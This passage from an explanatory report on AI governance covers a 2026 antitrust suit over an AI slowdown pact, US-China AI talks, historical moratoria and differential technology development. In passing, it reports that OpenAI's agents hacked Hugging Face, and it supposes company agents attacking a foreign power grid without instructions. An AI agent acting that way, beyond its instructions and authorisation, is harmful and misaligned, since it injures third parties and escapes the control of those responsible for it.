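On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the leaders' public replies to Amodei completed an unlawful deal that would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint uses the companies' own words. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would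 not wait for one.

Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract, especially when nobody has settled how much to slow down. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against attending the next meeting.

AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption broad enough to cover any slowdown could also cover an agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out.

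Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He wants regulators to explain which safety agreements they would tolerate, and thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, and the law would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pact, though not those in China.

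### What governments have agreed

Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that several leaders asked the United Nations for international action in the week after the lawsuit. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

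On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents had hacked that summer. They asked for common standards for testing models and better reporting of incidents. These measures would help governments notice danger but not limit how capable a company's AI could become.

Aguirre wanted much more, including a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also called on every country to bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. This would give countries without frontier developers some influence over those that have them, although a company might give up a small market to stay ahead in a large one.

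Trump gave America's lead over China as a reason to avoid restrictions. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he was claiming that W is close to 1. A president who believes that and thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to hold back, whatever China promises.

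Even so, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that week in Washington to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

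A quick warning through the channel could still prevent retaliation if an American company's agents attacked a Chinese power grid without instructions and officials in Beijing assumed that Washington had ordered it. Regular reports of such incidents might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. But neither side has to slow down, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

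Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This restricts how armies use AI but not how powerful it may become. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would still count as involved, and an outsider would struggle to tell that officer from one who exercises judgement.

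Competition continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A binding limit on development would have to specify what the two countries may not build, how each could check on the other, and what would happen to a country that cheated. The two governments have announced nothing of this kind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the main issue left unresolved in Shenzhen is tariffs.

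## What earlier bans and moratoria achieved

Governments and scientists have held back several useful technologies, some for months and others for decades. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI development, and many people doubt, despite these precedents, that one would hold, because they think nobody can stop a useful technology.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people often slow technologies because of worries about safety or ethics, as they have with nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. She also thinks commercial pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay in developing penicillin shows that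 people can neglect a valuable idea, but it is weaker evidence that they can hold back a technology once companies are spending heavily on it.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that the record is patchy but better than one would expect given the interests of those involved.

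After some bans and moratoria, people resumed the work, either as before or under regulation. Only the cases in which people gave up a technology for good are precedents for a permanent prohibition.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared this might turn harmless microbes into ones that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of drug resistance. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists thought it unnecessary.

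The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work should resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched precautions to four levels of risk, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The statement also deferred a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for toxins.

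The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments they required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

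Compliance became less reliable as the commercial value of the work became clear. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) describes how Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed Berg's letter while Stanford was preparing to patent their cloning methods. Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer cofounded the company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule the NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists kept working with the results for a time after discovering the breach. The public learned of it through rumours and reporters.

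The rules were strict about natural animal DNA, which might carry unknown viruses, so Genentech legally avoided them by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. This arguably removed the danger too. A developer who reached a forbidden level of AI with less computing power would also escape a rule written for the usual method, but the danger would remain.

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. By 1995 most such experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer wrote that millions of them had caused no documented harm to public health. The pause therefore prevented no known disaster. It is good evidence that researchers will obey a short, narrow halt, but it can't show whether a halt would make a dangerous technology safe.

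In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) credited the conference's success to scientists who raised the alarm about their own work and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition formed. He expected similar conferences to fail in later disputes where economic self-interest or conflicts over values were strong. AI developers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but only after investors had put enormous sums into it.

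### CFCs and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better precedent for closing down an established industry. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and made foam, and factories produced about a million tonnes a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a drastic thinning of the ozone over Antarctica each spring.

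Two years later, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Rich countries stopped production by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and helped poorer countries pay to stop by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

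Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the replacements, so a ban did not destroy its business. Many of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

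Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the ban on ozone-depleting gases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one such gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. A few years of violations set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, so there was time to detect and stop them.

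### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has 188 member states and no system of inspection. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another in the fifty years since. But the treaty bans having the weapons as well as using them, and one of its original members broke it on a huge scale.

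Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors, rather than the treaty's own procedures, exposed the programme.

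Inspections might have helped the two sides trust each other as well as catch cheats. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, said that until he toured American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme.

The Soviet case is discouraging because the military temptation was fairly modest. Germ weapons act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and both superpowers already had nuclear weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969 without much sacrifice. However, hiding a programme was easy because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The United States later rejected a proposed method of verification partly to protect commercial secrets, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI companies would object to inspectors reading their code for the same reason.

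### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a much stronger temptation, since they can deter an invasion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, five states kept theirs and the other members promised not to build any. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

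The treaty was only part of the reason countries did not build nuclear weapons. Many gave up the idea because an ally promised to protect them, or because a bomb would have been expensive and provoked their neighbours. Treaty members could also get help with civilian nuclear power, which was a partial substitute for weapons.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspection systems built around tracking physical things, namely nuclear materials and the missiles and aircraft that would deliver a bomb. Even so, an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections and sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme. Inspections could not hold a later US government to that agreement. The United States left it in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and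 Iran later began to exceed the limits.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stops more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on AI would keep other countries from catching up with the United States and China, but a misaligned superintelligence would most likely come from one of the leaders. A closer model is therefore the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals and inspected each other's. These worked for decades, but Russia halted inspections under the latest one in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agreement could likewise collapse over a dispute about Taiwan or tariffs, even if both sides were complying.

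### Cloned and gene-edited children

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and there is still no confirmed case of it.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations inherit. According to *Trust in Science*, the debate about it followed the same course as the debate about recombinant DNA, with informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, then a conference. The organisers of a 2015 summit declared that using the technique to produce children would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that, of the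 96 countries with a relevant policy, 75 prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China then made such work a specific crime. Several American scientists had known of his plans and failed to stop him. The case became public because a journalist found the clinical trial in a registry and He then announced the births himself, so a more discreet researcher might have escaped notice for years.

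Few parents had a strong reason to want the embryo editing that He Jiankui offered. Fathers with HIV can already have uninfected children, and most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened. Grace finds it striking that countries have held back, without a treaty, from altering people's genes, even though genetic changes could make a country more competitive. But nobody yet knows how to edit an embryo to make a cleverer or healthier adult, so the advantage that governments have passed up is still mostly hypothetical.

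### How AI compares

| Technology | Incentive to continue | Could outsiders see a breach? | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, then profit | Mostly through insiders and reporters | Safer bacteria and synthetic genes | Short delay, then regulation that loosened |
| CFCs | An established industry | Yes, by measuring the air | Other chemicals | Almost complete abandonment |
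| Biological weapons | Limited military value | Rarely | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Abandonment by most states, and a vast secret breach |
| Nuclear weapons | National survival | Often, because the plants are large | Alliances and civilian nuclear power | Four more nuclear states after 1968, and restraint by most others |
| Cloned or edited children | Weak so far | Rarely | Fertility treatment and embryo screening | Bans that have mostly held, with one known violator |
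| Superintelligence | Very large profits and military power | Large training runs, yes; research and copied models, seldom | Specialised AI, for some purposes | Undecided |

Disapproval and the threat of punishment were usually enough when the incentive to break a ban was weak, even though cheating was easy to hide. When the incentive was strong, restraint lasted only if others could detect cheating and those who held back could get much of what they wanted another way. The Soviet programme shows how badly a treaty can fail when a government sees some advantage in cheating and expects nobody to notice.

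AI's commercial value makes it harder to restrict than most of these technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Each could have brought benefits worth billions of dollars a year or more, but much of that would have gone to the public, so companies had less reason to fight for it than those sums suggest. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies, by contrast, charge their customers directly. Maas adds that past projects were easier to drop when they were far from finished and had nothing to sell until then. AI developers can sell each model they build along the way.

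A substitute for CFCs only has to keep food cold. Specialised AI might replace superintelligence in drug discovery, but it is much less useful to a company that wants to automate all work or a government that wants military dominance.

Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a handful, and its weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying a model takes almost no resources, while building another bomb requires more uranium or plutonium. A government also could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model.

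Peter Barnett also cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability may be falling as much as 60-fold a year, compared with the threefold fall that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 30 in two years. He thinks a government's refusal to accept inspectors can be reversed, but that discovering better algorithms or creating a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips soon, even if they have not decided to restrict anything.

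No event has yet built support for restricting AI as the ozone hole did for restricting CFCs. The attack by OpenAI's agents changed Amodei's mind about slowing down, but not President Trump's. A disaster isn't always necessary, since biologists paused recombinant DNA work without one. Nor does a disaster guarantee a sensible response. AI Impacts argues that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors more carefully, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

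Perceived unfairness could be another obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One researcher it cites warns that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's technological lead. China might see a freeze at today's level of AI as such a proposal.

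Supporters of a ban that ends once AI is safe also have little treaty law to copy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined the main nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. The NIH guidelines are a better model because they included a procedure for revising the rules as evidence came in.

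The most important difference is how much each ban could fail without causing disaster. The Montreal Protocol survived illegal factories, and the spread of nuclear weapons to four more countries has not so far led to a nuclear war. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a prohibition on superintelligence that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still fail. A slowdown can work despite more cheating, because it only has to gain time. Amodei estimates that even one or two years of extra safety research would be very valuable. The precedents give more reason to expect a delay of that length than a ban that nobody breaks.

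### How far the cases can be trusted

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the different conditions. CFCs had substitutes, visible emissions and a dramatic warning, so nobody can tell whether two of the three would have been enough.

Researchers also choose their cases knowing how they ended. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* page says AI Impacts looks for examples by brainstorming, asking people and searching what others have written, which favours famous ones. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes CFCs and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases it has not investigated. Many of Maas's 160 candidates also need further study.

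People may have dropped some technologies cited as examples of restraint because they worked badly. Maas writes that electric cars lost ground in America in the early 1900s because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Such cases don't show whether people could give up a technology that works well.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas argues that people remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they turned down. Historians may therefore underestimate how often restraint succeeds, but they may also miss its failures. In 1988, historians had no proof that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and a secret programme that closed without a defector might never come to light.

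## Choosing which technologies to develop first

Even if people cannot avoid a dangerous technology forever, they may be able to develop protection against it first, by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed this approach, called differential development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while many countries act independently and surveillance is limited. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

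Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, separate technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it:

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Easy ways to design pathogens |
| Safety | Makes a risky technology itself less dangerous | Codes that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
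| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Differential development requires people to predict a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and cite low-emission energy as a precedent. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. But safety features often work poorly if engineers add them late. For example, Anders Sandberg, a coauthor of the paper, notes in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development* that the American military resented the nuclear codes and may have set them to all zeros.

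### The same inventions in a different order

Suppose biologists will eventually invent both an easy way to design pathogens and a way to detect outbreaks and produce vaccines within weeks. Suppose also that once pathogen design is easy, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody releases a pathogen that kills 100 million people, unless the defences already exist and stop it.

| Timetable | Easy pathogen design | Rapid detection and vaccines | Years without protection | Expected deaths in those years |
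|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen design first | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 20 million |
| Both ten years later | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 20 million |
| Both twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 10 million |
| Defences first | Year 20 | Year 10 | None | None |

Developing defences before the technologies they guard against removes the period in which people are unprotected. Speeding up all technology also helps, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, but it only shortens that period, and delaying all technology only postpones the danger. Early vaccines would also save people from natural epidemics.

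Developing the defences first matters less if they are imperfect. If they prevented 90% of the deaths, an expected 200,000 people a year would still die once both inventions existed, whichever came first. Over a century, that adds up to 20 million deaths, as many as in the unprotected decade. People would therefore still have reason to restrict pathogen design.

Sandberg's historical example is vaccines. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks earlier vaccines would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. That also assumes Europeans would have shared them with the people they were conquering.

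A more basic objection is that nobody can choose a safe order without knowing which inventions are dangerous. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that some orders are dangerous but assumes that people learn a technology's risk only by inventing it. Sandberg acknowledges that prediction often fails. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to build a stealth bomber.

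Some dangers are much easier to foresee. Cryptographers know that a powerful quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, so they are developing replacements before anyone has built one.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned differential development into a broader political programme. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto a month after it appeared. Buterin agreed that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade's delay is extremely harmful. But he argued that technology's direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead it in the right direction.

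Buterin also disagrees with people who want to halt progress. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that without totalitarian control, whoever cheats most on a general slowdown will get ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but doubts that such restraint can last forever.

His alternative, "d/acc", means acceleration that is defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. To pass his test, a technology must be more useful for building and protecting than for destroying, and not depend on the right people being in charge. Air filters pass. Constant surveillance of everyone might prevent some attacks, but it fails because whoever runs it could abuse it.

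Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people defeat with air filters, pocket virus detectors and voluntary precautions. For example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number and 60 per cent of infected people avoid passing on the virus, each case leads to 0.6 new cases on average, and the outbreak dies out without anyone having to force the other 40 per cent to cooperate.

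The physicist Michael Nielsen admires the programme but doubts that people can classify technologies so neatly. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that governments often describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect. An imperfect one can still be useful, because people who disagree about nuclear weapons can agree about air filters.

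Nielsen's more serious worry is "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make if people knew how. He thinks that if any exist, the only sensible protection is for nobody to discover them. A defence against a whole class of threats, such as a universal vaccine, might work against some recipes that nobody has foreseen. Otherwise, Nielsen's worry leads back to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge, which would be hard to enforce for the same reasons.

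### Slowing AI if defences are not ready

Defences take time to build and install. AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, so accelerating good technologies would not be enough. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism of his essay, and in 2025 he proposed two ways to slow or restrain AI.

Buterin would start with legal liability, mainly for users but also for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. Users who might have to pay for damage would rather use tools they could direct closely than autonomous systems. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security, but it might also bankrupt an owner who had taken reasonable care. He concedes that liability would not restrain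 armies.

If liability were not enough, he would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would contain a lock that let them run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, gave their approval each week. The same approval would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or an army.

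This design may make a pause too easy to start. Any one of the three bodies could shut down hospitals' AI systems along with dangerous research, so a government that gained control of one body could threaten the world's supply of AI computing. The lock would also not affect chips made without it.

Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, better algorithms would make up for a 90 per cent cut in available computing power in about two years, and a 99 per cent cut in about four. The 60-fold yearly improvement that Peter Barnett cites would shorten these periods to about seven months and just over a year. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need chips for experiments. Even so,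 the pause would be useful mainly for installing defences that could outlast it.

### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also make preparing society for AI their priority. The essay announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate species.

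Kapoor and colleagues sort responses to AI by whether people take its power to transform society seriously, and whether they take seriously the laws, habits and organisations that limit its effects. They think many AI executives recognise the power but ignore the limits. They find the same mistake among some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities. Other people recognise the limits but try to preserve existing institutions at any cost, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. People who take both seriously and want to reform institutions belong to what the paper calls the "missing quadrant".

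Suppose a future AI could find and exploit flaws in a water company's control software. A ban would be meant to stop anyone from building that AI. Controls on developers would require them to test it and add safeguards before releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues' approach would also have the water company repair its software, keep manual controls and practise using them. These precautions would still help if another country broke the ban or someone stole the model.

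They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences beyond aligning models or limiting their spread. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while sceptics point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think we should then ask how to make trials faster. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI that halved the discovery time would save two years. A reform that cut the testing time by a quarter would also save two years, without a more capable AI. The reform would have to preserve the checks that helped Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market.

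Resilience is much less useful against a catastrophe that nobody survives, because restoring something like a water system after an attack takes people. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which would leave time to adapt. As evidence that AI cannot yet automate open-ended research, they cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. If a later system could do such research and act faster than institutions could respond, preparations outside the AI companies would not be a substitute for limits on building it.

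### Tools that help both attackers and defenders

The same AI can often attack or defend a computer system. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that an AI that can investigate a target can also monitor a company's own weaknesses, and one that can write malware can also write security tools. It proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have. In a later paper, quoted in Wen's *differential technology development* (2024), Bostrom makes the broader point that it matters who develops a technology and in what context.

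Suppose an AI company gives defenders a new model three months before releasing it to everyone. A bank that finds and repairs the flaws in its systems within a month is ready before the release. A small hospital that takes a year remains exposed for nine months after the release. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, AI can favour defence only if organisations invest in it. Public money for slow organisations might therefore do more good than a better tool for the bank.

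Defense may be harder in biology than in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but health workers have to deliver a vaccine to each person while the disease keeps spreading. Research meant to protect people could also help attackers, so funders need to ask who will be able to use the results first.

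### Who pays and who chooses

Markets often provide too little protection because its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Someone who filters the air in an office, for example, also protects the workers' families. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He complains that Buterin's first essay never explained how to make safety more profitable.

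Buterin's later answer includes new ways to fund public goods. One of them, quadratic funding, favours projects with many supporters. In its simplest form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations would therefore receive $10,000, while one with a single $100 donation would receive only $100. Buterin concedes that this can become a popularity contest in which useful but obscure work gets nothing. He has since proposed asking jurors to compare pairs of projects and using competing AI models to extend their judgements to thousands of others.

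Governments can also subsidise safer technologies directly. Sandberg observes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90 per cent, so subsidies for early buyers can eventually make a safer substitute cheap enough to sell without them.

Somebody still has to decide which technologies to support, and Buterin does not trust central authorities to make that choice. Sandberg replies that protective work does not need everyone's agreement. If 20 funders each have a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good defence, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it. Stopping a dangerous project is harder, because if 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

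This argument for having many funders works only if they can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Some scientists have made viruses more transmissible to prepare for pandemics, which is risky because a virus could escape. With many independent funders, such a project is likely to find support even if most of them consider it reckless.

### When AI advances everything at once

Sandberg concedes that differential development works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. A more capable AI model might speed up vaccine design and pathogen design equally, in which case funding "AI for good" would do little to improve the order in which inventions arrive.

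One response is to choose priorities within AI research. Sandberg wants researchers to find ways to make powerful AI safe before it is built. Buterin would first build tools that people direct, then highly autonomous agents, and would later connect human minds more closely with machines. These priorities can be hard to separate from general progress in AI. For example, training models on human feedback, a method safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers.

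Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want superintelligence early. According to Sandberg, they argue that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from almost every other danger, including engineered diseases and advanced nanotechnology, so it should come before those technologies. Sandberg does not endorse the argument, and notes that superintelligence might create new dangers or fail to handle existing ones.

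The best order depends on how the risk from AI compares with the other risks that AI would remove. Suppose that other technologies carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that ten more years of safety research would cut the risk of launching a superintelligence from 10 per cent to 5. Waiting would add about one percentage point of risk from other technologies but remove five from AI. Launching earlier would be safer only if the other risks exceeded about 0.5 per cent a year, or if the extra decade of research reduced the risk from AI by much less.
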